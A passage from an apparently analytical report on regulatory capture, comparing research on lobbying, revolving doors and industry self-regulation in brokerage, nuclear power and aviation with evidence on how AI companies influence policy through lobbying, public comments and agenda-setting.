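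Who signs a comment can matter as well as what is in it. Maraam Dwidar found that agencies are especially likely to change rules for coalitions of different kinds of organisations, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*. Officials may see a varied coalition as a sign that a change will not simply help one industry at another's expense. Or varied coalitions may form only around requests that few people oppose, which would succeed anyway.

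### Before the draft and after the comments

Much of the bargaining may be over by the time a draft appears. In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, Susan Yackee (2012) studied private contacts with seven federal transport agencies while they were still deciding what to propose. She chose 19 rules that had begun with an advance notice, in which an agency asks questions before drafting a rule. Her team telephoned people who had answered those notices, and 133 of the 230 in the sample took part.

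Of the 126 who answered the question, 49 said they had also talked to officials off the record, most often in person. Yackee estimated that such contact raised a participant's chance of seeing the rule change in the direction they wanted, towards more or less regulation, from 58 to 82 percent. People who made private contact were also more likely to have given the agency data, studies or draft wording, as theories of informational lobbying describe.

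Government bodies, mostly state transport departments, made up 39 percent of the participants who had private contacts, compared with 31 percent for business and 31 percent for all other groups combined. The government participants also rated their own influence higher than the other groups rated theirs.

The agencies withdrew seven of the 19 rules before they took effect. Private contact seemed to help people who wanted a rule stopped, but that result rests on only 41 respondents, and Yackee called it suggestive. The main result has weaknesses too. People chose whether to contact officials, and may have been quicker to call those who already agreed with them. The sample left out anyone who telephoned without also sending a written answer, and most federal rules do not begin with an advance notice.

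Lobbyists get another chance to influence important rules after the public comment period, when the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews them. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* summarises a study by Simon Haeder and Susan Yackee in which rules that drew more lobbying at that office changed more. The Center, an advocacy group, also reports that the process tends to favour business lobbyists, who usually want weaker protections. Controversy could explain part of the link, since a rule that many people dislike will attract more lobbying and may also need more revision.

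According to the Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014), policy historians, by contrast, often credit significant changes to advocacy groups that claim to represent the public, not to the far more numerous businesses and trade associations. The influence these historians report has also not grown since the 1960s, despite the huge increase in lobbying. But they mostly write about changes that happened, so if businesses spend much of their effort preventing change, their successes will seldom appear in these histories.

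### Officials with an eye on their next job

Officials may also favour a company that hasn't lobbied them, because they would like to work there. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, tested this at the US Patent and Trademark Office, where each examiner decides many applications from many firms. Examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. They were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. These patterns are harder to explain by examiners and firms with similar views finding each other.

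The additional patents seem to have been worse, because later patents cited them less often, and economists use citations as a rough measure of quality. Tabakovic and Wollmann called their results suggestive of regulatory capture. Their evidence supports the term better than most research in this field does, because it includes some measure of harm as well as signs of favouritism. They still had to infer the examiners' motives from patterns in the data.

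### Which findings carry over to AI

The findings on access probably apply to AI policy, since AI lobbyists deal with the same Congress. CREDO's emails said that the donors had given to campaigns, but not that they had given to the legislator being contacted. Spending on one race might therefore help a donor get access to other legislators. If so, the money AI campaign groups spent in 2026 would be more useful than their election results suggest. The largest developers may gain least, because officials already want to hear from them. Smaller companies and safety groups have more trouble getting meetings.

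The fee premium for connections should also hold among the lobbying firms that AI companies hire. But Bertrand and colleagues did not study companies' own research staff, so their findings don't establish that connections matter more than expertise in AI policy generally.

Love's two-thirds figure does not transfer well to AI because it describes binding federal rules, while many federal notices on AI only ask for information or lead to voluntary guidance. An agency that issues guidance usually has no binding text to change and less reason to fear a lawsuit over an unanswered comment. This makes influence harder to measure in AI. Tran and colleagues studied comments on AI policy but could not test for influence because many of the notices had not led to any regulation.

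Susan Yackee's findings on early private contact are likely to apply best to AI, because officials are still deciding what to propose for much AI regulation and need data and workable wording. Industry's position could be stronger than it was in transport. State transport departments run roads and could tell federal officials from experience what would work, but few public bodies have comparable experience of building or running frontier models.

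The tobacco findings apply only partly to AI. By the time the FDA wrote its rules, scientists outside the industry had studied smoking for decades, so an official could reasonably be suspicious of a claim that had not passed peer review. Independent AI researchers also publish much of their work before review, so the same test would exclude a lot of good evidence, though a conflict of interest is still a useful warning sign.

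The patent study is most relevant to people who test or certify AI models. Because government testers cannot block a release, a company currently gains less from a lenient tester than it would from a lenient patent examiner. It would gain more if governments began to license models or if, as Ball proposes, certification protected developers from lawsuits. Patent examiners make enough decisions for researchers to compare how they treat different firms. The American testing centre carries out far fewer evaluations, so favouritism there would be harder to detect.

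## When industry regulates itself: brokerage, nuclear power and aviation

In some American industries, companies rather than the government employ the people who check on them. Stockbrokers fund an organisation that writes and enforces rules for brokers, nuclear power companies inspect one another's plants, and Boeing engineers approve much of Boeing's design work on the government's behalf. Supporters of these arrangements argue, as many AI developers do, that the industry understands its own work better than any agency could.

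### Brokerage

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms and the model for the standards body that the leading AI developers are planning. It was formed in 2007, though Congress first authorised bodies of this kind in 1938. FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and the 630,000 people registered to work for them, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so expulsion normally puts a firm out of business.

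FINRA reserves 11 of the 22 seats on its board for public members, ten for the industry and one for its chief executive. The public members cannot have a material business relationship with a brokerage firm. Some of the industry seats go to firms of a particular size, so the largest firms cannot fill them all.

The board must submit each proposed rule change to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises the securities markets. The SEC publishes the proposal for public comment and approves it only if it is consistent with securities law. If member firms persuaded the board to let brokers stop recording why they recommended an investment, investors' groups could object publicly and the SEC could reject the change. The SEC also examines FINRA's budget, pay and regulatory work. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

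FINRA costs taxpayers nothing. Most of its money comes from fees on member firms, and other regulators pay it for services such as monitoring trading on stock exchanges. It also keeps the fines it collects, but spends them only on specific purposes its board approves. For example, FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists $22.6 million for education and training. In 2025 the board returned $150 million in fees to member firms after a year of heavy trading.

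The 2025 figures below come from the annual report and the earlier ones from FINRA's *Key Statistics*.

| Year | Firms expelled | Individuals barred | Individuals suspended | Restitution ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 246 | 375 | $25.2 million |
| 2021 | 1 | 269 | 386 | $47.0 million |
| 2022 | 7 | 227 | 328 | $26.2 million |
| 2023 | 5 | 178 | 257 | $7.5 million |
| 2024 | 4 | 182 | 354 | $24.0 million |
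| 2025 | 1 | 187 | 235 | $17.1 million |

In 2025 FINRA expelled or barred about three in every 10,000 firms and the same share of registered individuals. These low rates could mean that most brokers behave well or that FINRA is lenient. They also exclude the investigations that FINRA settled informally and the 1,729 cases it referred to the SEC and other authorities. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts cases differently from FINRA, found 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 the year before. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) describes a steady fall over the past decade. But ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports from the same analysis that fines rose from $59 million to $75 million.

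PIABA, an association of lawyers who sue brokers on behalf of investors, argued in its *FINRA Governance Review* that brokerage firms exert "substantial control" over FINRA through its board. Waddell reported PIABA's finding that six of 13 current and recent public governors appeared to have conflicts of interest. One was the co-chief executive of the world's largest hedge fund, and another was a former industry governor whom FINRA had relabelled as public. PIABA's members have a professional interest in criticising FINRA, but anyone can check these examples. Public governors held 13 of the 24 seats when PIABA wrote. They now hold half, so they can no longer outvote the other governors combined.

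Executives of small firms make the opposite complaint, that FINRA targets their firms because they lack the resources to fight back (InvestmentNews, *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire*, 2026). If they are right, FINRA's enforcement would favour large established firms even where its rules are neutral.

Ramzanali and Lenhart quote a stronger criticism from the advocacy group Better Markets, which sees "little evidence" that FINRA can police brokers adequately, even with the SEC behind it. They also point out that federal courts have tied FINRA's legitimacy to SEC supervision. In 2024, for example, a federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling the brokerage firm Alpine Securities until the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

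### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. A panel appointed by President Carter recommended such a body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO and funds it through dues.

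INPO's staff carry out inspections with engineers from other companies' plants. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, the companies help develop INPO's standards but INPO makes the final decision. Some members challenged INPO's authority in its first five years, but a review by senior executives gave it more authority.

INPO grades each plant, and chief executives learn one another's grades in private. It cannot fine a company or revoke a licence, but if a plant does not improve, INPO takes the matter to the company's board, which may replace the managers or shut the plant down. A poor grade can also raise the company's insurance premium or reduce its cover.

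INPO lacks the formal powers of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which licenses plants, inspects them and can order them to close. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, credits INPO with a surprising success, which he attributes to "communitarian regulation", in which companies with a shared fate hold one another to common standards. As his title suggests, each company's future depended on how well the others ran their plants, because the public and Congress might not tolerate a second Three Mile Island anywhere.

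The case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO's peer pressure still depended on the NRC. INPO had criticised the plant's management in private for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC learned that control room operators had been sleeping on duty, and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent a scathing letter to the company's board, and the company's top executives left soon afterwards.

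American law also gives each company a financial stake in the others' safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute, up to a limit that is now more than $150 million per reactor. A company with four reactors could therefore owe over $600 million for an accident at another company's plant. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, calls this a "suicide pact" and argues that it drove the companies to found INPO. He adds that membership is voluntary only in theory, because a plant outside INPO would be almost impossible to insure.

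No American commercial reactor has melted down since 1979. Reactors also run more reliably. In slides for Stanford's CISAC, a research centre on international security, the former INPO chief James Ellis put their typical availability at about 91 percent from 2007 to 2014. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the NRC also tightened its oversight after the accident and operators gained experience. But INPO and NRC inspectors both missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Ellis described self-regulation as "not perfect and not sufficient".

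INPO also keeps its inspection reports confidential. Managers probably admit more to inspectors who will not publish what they hear, but the public has to rely on the NRC to learn how safe a plant is. The NRC works closely with INPO and endorses some of its programmes, and INPO wrote a section of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, the official account that the United States gives other countries.

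The companies also pressed for changes in how the NRC regulated them. In the mid-1990s their complaints led Congress to demand more objective performance criteria and more freedom in how plants met them, according to the Innovation Reform Project (2026). The NRC introduced a new oversight system along these lines in 2000. This is clear evidence of influence but not, by itself, of capture, because measuring results instead of paperwork may well have made plants safer.

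INPO leaves lobbying to a separate association, the Nuclear Energy Institute. This separation mattered in 2010, when a presidential commission on the BP oil spill considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted any such body to supplement strong federal regulation. The commission concluded in 2011 that the American Petroleum Institute was a compromised source of safety standards because it was also the oil industry's main lobbyist. The industry still set up its new safety centre inside that institute.

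### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules for aircraft, but it lets manufacturers' employees decide whether a design meets many of them. At Boeing these employees are called authorised representatives. Boeing pays them, but they act for the FAA when they approve a test or a design.

The practical argument for delegation is strong. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026) estimates that the FAA has about 400 certification engineers and Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from nine foreign aviation authorities, NASA and the FAA itself, to review the aircraft's certification. The team's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), notes that most aviation authorities delegate, and that delegation does not in itself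 compromise safety if the authority stays closely involved.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, and designed it to rely on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the oncoming air.

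The fullest account of what Boeing withheld is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020):

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
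- In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Their minutes warned that calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan.
- In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Hours later it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who approved the request did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.
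- Also in 2016, an authorised representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, which were central to both crashes. The representative did not tell the FAA.

Some of this was legal. For example, Boeing had no duty to report the simulator test. As the theory of checkable claims predicts, the FAA could infer nothing from Boeing's silence because it did not know about the test.

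Boeing's representatives also worked under pressure. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents said they felt "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, in one case over lightning protection on the 787.

Democratic staff wrote the House report and blamed "regulatory capture" at the FAA, but other inquiries support much of what they wrote. The international team found that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and too few experienced specialists. DOT OIG, the Transportation Department's internal watchdog, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that the representatives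 were independent enough. A Senate Commerce Committee inquiry under a Republican chairman found that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests during the recertification that followed the crashes.

The 737 MAX meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture better than most cases. Hardly anyone disputes that the public interest required an aircraft that pilots could control, and Boeing's minutes show that it wanted to avoid closer scrutiny. But Boeing influenced the approval of MCAS mainly by keeping officials ignorant rather than by winning them over, and officials loyal to the public can make the same mistake if they lack the facts.

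The FAA took back from Boeing the power to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished aircraft is safe to fly, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA staff issued them in alternate weeks. The FAA found similar production quality in both sets of weeks and announced that Boeing would issue all the certificates again from 20 July 2026 (FAA 2026). The comparison was a sensible way to test whether Boeing's staff were more lenient than the government's, but it covered only whether Boeing builds aircraft to the approved design, and the MCAS flaw was in the design itself.

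### How the conditions compare

These are only three cases, all American, but they differ in ways that matter for AI.

| Condition | Brokerage | Nuclear power | Aviation | Frontier AI in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body that can overrule the industry | SEC | NRC | FAA, though it lacked key facts about MCAS | None with routine power over releases |
| Companies pay for one another's accidents | Only in part, through a fund for customers of failed firms | Yes | No | No |
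| Outcomes outsiders can check | Partly, through trading records | Mostly, through shutdowns and inspections | Crashes, but design flaws may stay hidden until then | Few |
| Company can refuse to take part | No | In theory, but it would struggle to get insurance | It can refuse delegation but not certification | Yes |

Self-regulation does not seem to need all of these conditions. Brokers pay for very little of one another's misconduct, but the law makes them join FINRA. No law makes nuclear companies join INPO, but insurance has much the same effect. The closest thing to a common requirement is a public body that can overrule the industry, and the 737 MAX shows that legal power is not enough if that body does not know what to look for.

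AI developers do not yet have such a body above them. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, but informal negotiations ended the restrictions within weeks, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. Export controls were not designed to set safety standards, so a standards organisation could not rely on them as FINRA relies on securities law.

An accident at one AI developer would only partly harm the others. A disaster with one company's model would probably bring stricter rules for all of them, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. But no law makes Google pay for an accident at OpenAI, and Google might gain customers from it. When the nuclear companies founded INPO, most of them sold electricity in separate territories and had little to lose by helping one another. AI developers sell competing products to the same customers, and some of their rivals are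 Chinese companies that an American body could not discipline.

The Forum has some of INPO's advantages. Its six members are few enough to watch one another, and it leaves lobbying to other associations. But its published work does not include inspecting members, and most of its board members hold policy posts, whereas Ellis put the involvement of chief executives first among his reasons for INPO's success. A developer can also leave the Forum and keep selling its models, while a broker expelled from FINRA cannot keep selling securities. Large customers could change that by refusing to buy from developers outside a credible standards body, much as insurers did for nuclear power.

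Checking outcomes is probably the hardest condition to meet. An unplanned reactor shutdown is easy to see, but OpenAI took about two months to notice the Australian breach. California and New York now require the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to state officials, but a worrying result in an internal test, like the one in Boeing's simulator in 2012, would not necessarily count as one.

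## What filings, public comments and interviews show about AI policy

AI developers have no regulator equivalent to the SEC or the NRC, so for now they affect AI rules mainly by trying to persuade legislators and agencies. Researchers have looked for signs of this in lobbying reports, public comments, interviews and news stories. These sources cover different stages of policymaking, and some of them seem to contradict one another.

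### What AI companies spend

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). That was 22 percent more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. POGO's totals come from the companies' disclosures, which add up to about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

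Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown faster than OpenAI's. Fakti (2026), a Bulgarian news site citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI spent $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, almost double the previous year's level, while Anthropic's spending almost tripled to $3.53 million. If half of POGO's $37 million belongs to 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent roughly $11 million in those six months, so Nvidia probably spent nearly as much as the other two combined.

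The combined $37 million therefore covers companies that want different things, and some of it probably paid for lobbyists who were arguing against each other. The Financial Times listed the AI companies' main issues as including data centres and their energy supply, the disclosure of model parameters, and federal rules on releasing new models. Nvidia, which sells chips, belongs to the association ITI, which opposed chip export bills that Anthropic supported.

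Anthropic alone spent more on lobbying in six months than the Frontier Model Forum received in its 2025 financial year. That fits the division of labour between the Forum and its members.

The campaign groups Leading the Future and Public First, rivals in the 2026 midterm elections, together spent about three times what the three companies spent on federal lobbying in nearly three years. Public First wants stricter rules, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was wrong when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But people with a stake in AI companies paid for part of both campaigns.

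A promise to spend can also influence officials. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views and oppose those who threatened America's technological future. One expert Wei and colleagues interviewed said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. If such a warning led a legislator not to propose a bill, spending records would not show it.

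Wei and colleagues cite Public Citizen's finding that the number of US federal lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 percent between 2022 and 2023, and that industry had hired 85 percent of them. An interviewee also pointed to a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI held by high-level members of the European Commission in 2023 were with industry.

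Critics of the companies produced both counts, but they used public records that others can check. The counts do not measure effort, since a lobbyist who mentioned AI in one meeting counts as much as one who worked only on AI. "Industry" also includes many companies that buy AI but do not develop it.

Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million to influence EU technology rules in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large companies. The total excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, and it covers rules on app stores, advertising and online platforms as well as AI. European and American totals are hard to compare because the EU defines lobbying more broadly.

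### What the reports leave out

An American lobbying report lists the subjects a company raised, but not what it asked for or how it divided its money among them. Anthropic's $3.53 million could have paid for lobbying for or against stricter rules on model releases, or mostly for work on electricity supply. POGO notes that the companies' positions vary and that some favour more oversight. Rising spending therefore does not show whether companies are pressing Congress for weaker or stronger rules.

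Lobbying reports also mostly leave out advertising. An interviewee in Wei and colleagues mentioned a $25 million TechNet campaign that presented positive uses of AI. That is more than three times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent on federal lobbying in their most expensive recent quarter. An advertisement that praises AI without mentioning a bill involves no contact with an official, so it would not normally appear in a lobbying report, though it may affect how voters and legislators see AI.

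Companies also pay for research. The Center for Data Innovation claimed that the EU's AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20 percent, according to SOMO. The Center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose supporters include Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. ITIF told SOMO that it would have reached the same conclusions without their money and that it has criticised large technology companies. SOMO replied that companies fund such groups because the groups' work will mostly support them.

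A company that wants favourable research can find researchers who already agree with it and help them publish more, without bribing anyone. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that AI companies often support academics this way. The practice resembles the legislative subsidy that Hall and Deardorff described, except that the help goes to a think tank instead of a legislator's office. Each study may be honest, but officials will see more studies on one side than they would without the funding.

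It can also be hard to tell whom an association represents. During the negotiations over the EU's Digital Markets Act, the Connected Commerce Council sent members of the European Parliament voting recommendations on behalf of a list of small businesses. Most of the businesses that journalists contacted did not remember signing. According to SOMO, a lobbying firm ran the Council and Google paid for its work on EU policy. The Council said it disclosed the partnership with Google on its website. SOMO also says Apple provides most of the funding for ACT, the app developers' association, and former employees told Bloomberg that Apple had a dominant role in its policy positions. ACT called any suggestion that its sponsors have a say over them "false and misleading".

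Some influence happens socially or through staffing. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues described private dinners, and one said hosts had stretched gift limits as far as they would go. Another said outside funders pay for some government posts, including technical posts that agencies or congressional offices could not otherwise afford. Officials in these posts may give excellent advice, but lobbying reports do not show who funds the posts.

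### Who brings evidence to agencies

Public comments are easier to study because agencies publish the full text. Tran and colleagues used them to test the worry that companies gain control of AI policy by supplying most of the information. They found 40 federal notices on AI, from ten agencies, that had led to an official response such as guidance or a report. The notices drew 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, mostly from individuals, along with near-identical letters from mass campaigns and files without usable text. That left 2,664 comments. Companies were the largest group, with 709.

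A language model then extracted the sources that each comment cited. The researchers checked its output against comments they had marked by hand. About four-fifths of the citations it extracted were correct, and it found at least four-fifths of those the researchers had marked. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and sorted the commenters into six types.

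Longer comments cite more sources, so the main analysis compared comments of equal length. The middle column below applies the researchers' ratios to their estimate for a company's comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Sources cited in a comment of typical length | Ratio to companies |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.62 |
| Companies | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| Trade associations | 6.7 | 1.67 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 2.15 |
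| Civil society groups | 9.3 | 2.32 |
| Universities | 9.6 | 2.40 |

The gap between companies and every group below them in the table is too large for chance to be a good explanation, so there is good evidence that trade associations document their claims more heavily than companies do. The evidence that civil society groups document theirs more heavily than associations is weak, because a difference of that size could arise by chance about 8 percent of the time.

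The kinds of sources cited also differed, with companies relying mostly on websites. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as companies did, and civil society groups cited more of every kind of source. Trade associations cited about as many research articles as companies, but 3.3 times as many legal sources and 2.3 times as many government documents.

Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with companies writing informally from experience and associations presenting the legal and governmental evidence. If an agency asked whether AI companies should have to report safety incidents, a software company might object on practical grounds, describing how it handles incidents and linking to its own web pages. Its association might cite the agency's statute and two court decisions to argue that the agency has no power to demand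 reports.

The study does not show that anyone planned this, because it compared companies as a group with associations as a group and did not match each company with its own association. An association that employs lawyers and has to speak for members with different products would probably cite more law anyway. The evidence of planning would be stronger if companies cited less law when their own association had commented on the same notice.

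"Companies" is also a very broad category. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so most of the 709 comments must have come from other businesses, and a comment from OpenAI might look quite different from the average. This weakens the researchers' argument that industry's calls for "evidence-based" AI policy conflict with how little it cites, because the businesses that cited little may not be the ones that made those calls.

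Commenters of all types often cited their own work. Just over half of the 779 organisations in this part of the analysis did so at least once, and 38 accounted for 55 percent of all such citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten companies, nine universities and six trade associations. When companies cited their own research papers, 64 percent were preprints, which had not yet been through peer review, compared with 39 percent for universities. But only 117 company citations were of this kind. Preprints are also normal in AI research, and commenters of every type cited them at similar rates overall.

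Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information. Their result is evidence against the simplest version of that idea, in which companies supply most of the references. It is only weak evidence against Wendy Wagner's version, in which companies gain power by sending more material than anyone else can answer, because comparing comments of equal length removes the effect of volume. The study also excluded every attachment after the first, including reports and research papers, and attachments are where a company would put the material if it wanted to overwhelm an agency.

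Citations are a poor measure of influence. Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used each source or what the agencies did with it. A developer's most valuable information may have no source to cite. For example, if a company tells an agency that a proposed test would take its engineers six weeks, that could change the rule more than 20 references to published research. The company's estimate is also much harder for the agency to check. A comment with few citations could come from a company with little to offer or from one with valuable unpublished knowledge.

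### What people who work on AI policy report

Interviews can reveal conversations that public comments and lobbying reports don't record. Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, and ten people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of whom were in Europe or the United Kingdom. One interview was with a group, so slightly more than 17 people took part. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

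The experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of industry influence in 15 interviews and advocacy in 13. Influence through academic research came up in 10, and companies' control over what officials learn about their products came up in nine. Only four experts thought donations and gifts were currently important, and one mentioned companies overwhelming officials with information.

These numbers do not measure how common each practice is. The interviewer showed the experts a list of mechanisms before asking which mattered most, and people are more likely to mention something they have just seen on a list than something they have to think of themselves. The researchers found the interviewees partly through referrals, so some may have known one another and shared impressions. The study also examined harmful influence, so it did not collect cases where industry advice had improved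 a policy.

Agenda-setting here means influence over which problems officials consider and which solutions they think of first. The experts gave several examples:

- companies tell officials that regulation would cost the United States its lead over China
- companies publish their own safety policies, which then become the starting point for regulation
- companies promote measurements that capture only a small part of a problem
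- companies steer a broad political argument into technical detail, where they know more than anyone else

The former congressional staffer compared that last tactic to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Even a legislator with a good case will struggle if the other side produces all the numbers. But some technical detail is necessary, because a rule that measures the wrong thing will not work. Officials would need enough independent knowledge to tell relevant details from distractions.

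The same staffer said that congressional offices with more technical staff seemed somewhat less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. Better-informed staff may recognise that an extreme rule would not work, or they may have absorbed the industry's view of what is reasonable. The interview is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and both may apply in the same office. The staffer also recalled experts from a cryptocurrency company who gave a congressional hearing "genuinely helpful information" mixed with "things that fit the company's goals".

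Trade associations came across in the interviews as more hostile to regulation than some of their members. A current congressional staffer said the associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Two experts from European think tanks thought the largest companies had more control than other members over what an association said. An expert at a technical research organisation said, "By far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus." Governments often defer to a position that a whole industry seems to share.

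That remark helps to explain how the Frontier Model Forum could influence policy without lobbying. In Krishna and Morgan's theory, officials have little reason to rely on agreement among advisers with the same bias. If officials rely on it anyway, an association could have considerable influence just by publishing positions its members agree on, as the Forum did on biological risk.

Most of the experts did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, although many worried about how much influence industry had. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that capture has already happened. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were not yet enforcing any rules written for general-purpose AI, so capture could not have taken the form of weak enforcement of those rules. Industry could still have prevented rules from being made, but that is hard to distinguish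 from the ordinary slowness of legislation.

Most of the experts feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three talked about companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that developers had little to protect because they had not yet turned their models into successful businesses. The other thought that a regulatory barrier would make little difference when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. The first reason is much weaker now that more than a billion people use AI. The former staffer described a milder version of the tactic, in which a large company asks the government to make its existing practices compulsory, so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up.

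The interviews excluded developers' staff, who could have said what their companies asked for in private and why, though they would also have had reasons to present it favourably. Officials who received the requests could have checked these accounts, but only two of the interviews were with people who had worked in government.

### What news stories can prove

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 ways companies might capture AI regulation, in five categories, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The two most common categories were efforts to shape public debate and what they call "elusion of law", which covers breaking laws or stretching their meaning.

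The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 that team members had shared in a private discussion forum. They chose the other 75 from Reuters coverage around the AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. To find these, they searched Google News, kept only Reuters stories whose headlines contained certain words, such as "openai", "musk", "ceo", "antitrust" and "regulat", and then picked relevant ones by title. This method favoured stories about companies and their disputes with governments.

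The choice of articles made a large difference:

| Finding | Articles from the researchers' forum (25) | Reuters articles (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles that mention lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles that mention the revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with no capture mechanism | 0 | 11 |

The team had shared the forum articles because they already seemed relevant, and the researchers acknowledge choosing that set to include capture. The Reuters figures are therefore the better guide to ordinary news coverage. The public summary by Birhane and colleagues says all 100 articles were published around the four events, but according to the paper, only the Reuters articles were selected that way.

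The researchers also found it hard to apply their own categories. Two people read each of the 100 articles independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed the differences and agreed on a final set. One reader had labelled a partnership between the AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of a government, and the pair dropped the label after narrowing its definition. Such discussion removes mistakes, but another team could well have reached a total other than 249.

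A larger problem is that many of the listed mechanisms involve no policy outcome. A company that breaks copyright law to train a model may have done something seriously wrong, but no official has changed a rule for its benefit. The list also includes exaggerating what AI can do and complaining about unfair treatment. Under the definition of regulatory capture that most of the research uses, these are at most attempts to influence policy.

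Even a story about a real attempt to influence policy seldom shows that the attempt had an effect, because officials may have had other reasons for making the same change. Birhane and colleagues say that their study does not measure how much capture occurs and cannot link the mechanisms of capture to regulatory outcomes. They nonetheless conclude that the findings show the "breadth and depth" of capture and that policymakers should treat it as an emergency, which goes beyond what their method can support.

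The study is more useful as a record of the arguments that accompany attempts at influence. In 49 of the 100 articles, someone used an argument that the researchers thought helped justify capture. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, and that rules are unnecessary red tape, in 15. Officials often repeated the companies' arguments about competitiveness. But a self-serving argument can still be correct. Some rules do stifle innovation, and counting how often people say so cannot show whether they were wrong about a particular rule.

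### Safety work as a case against rules

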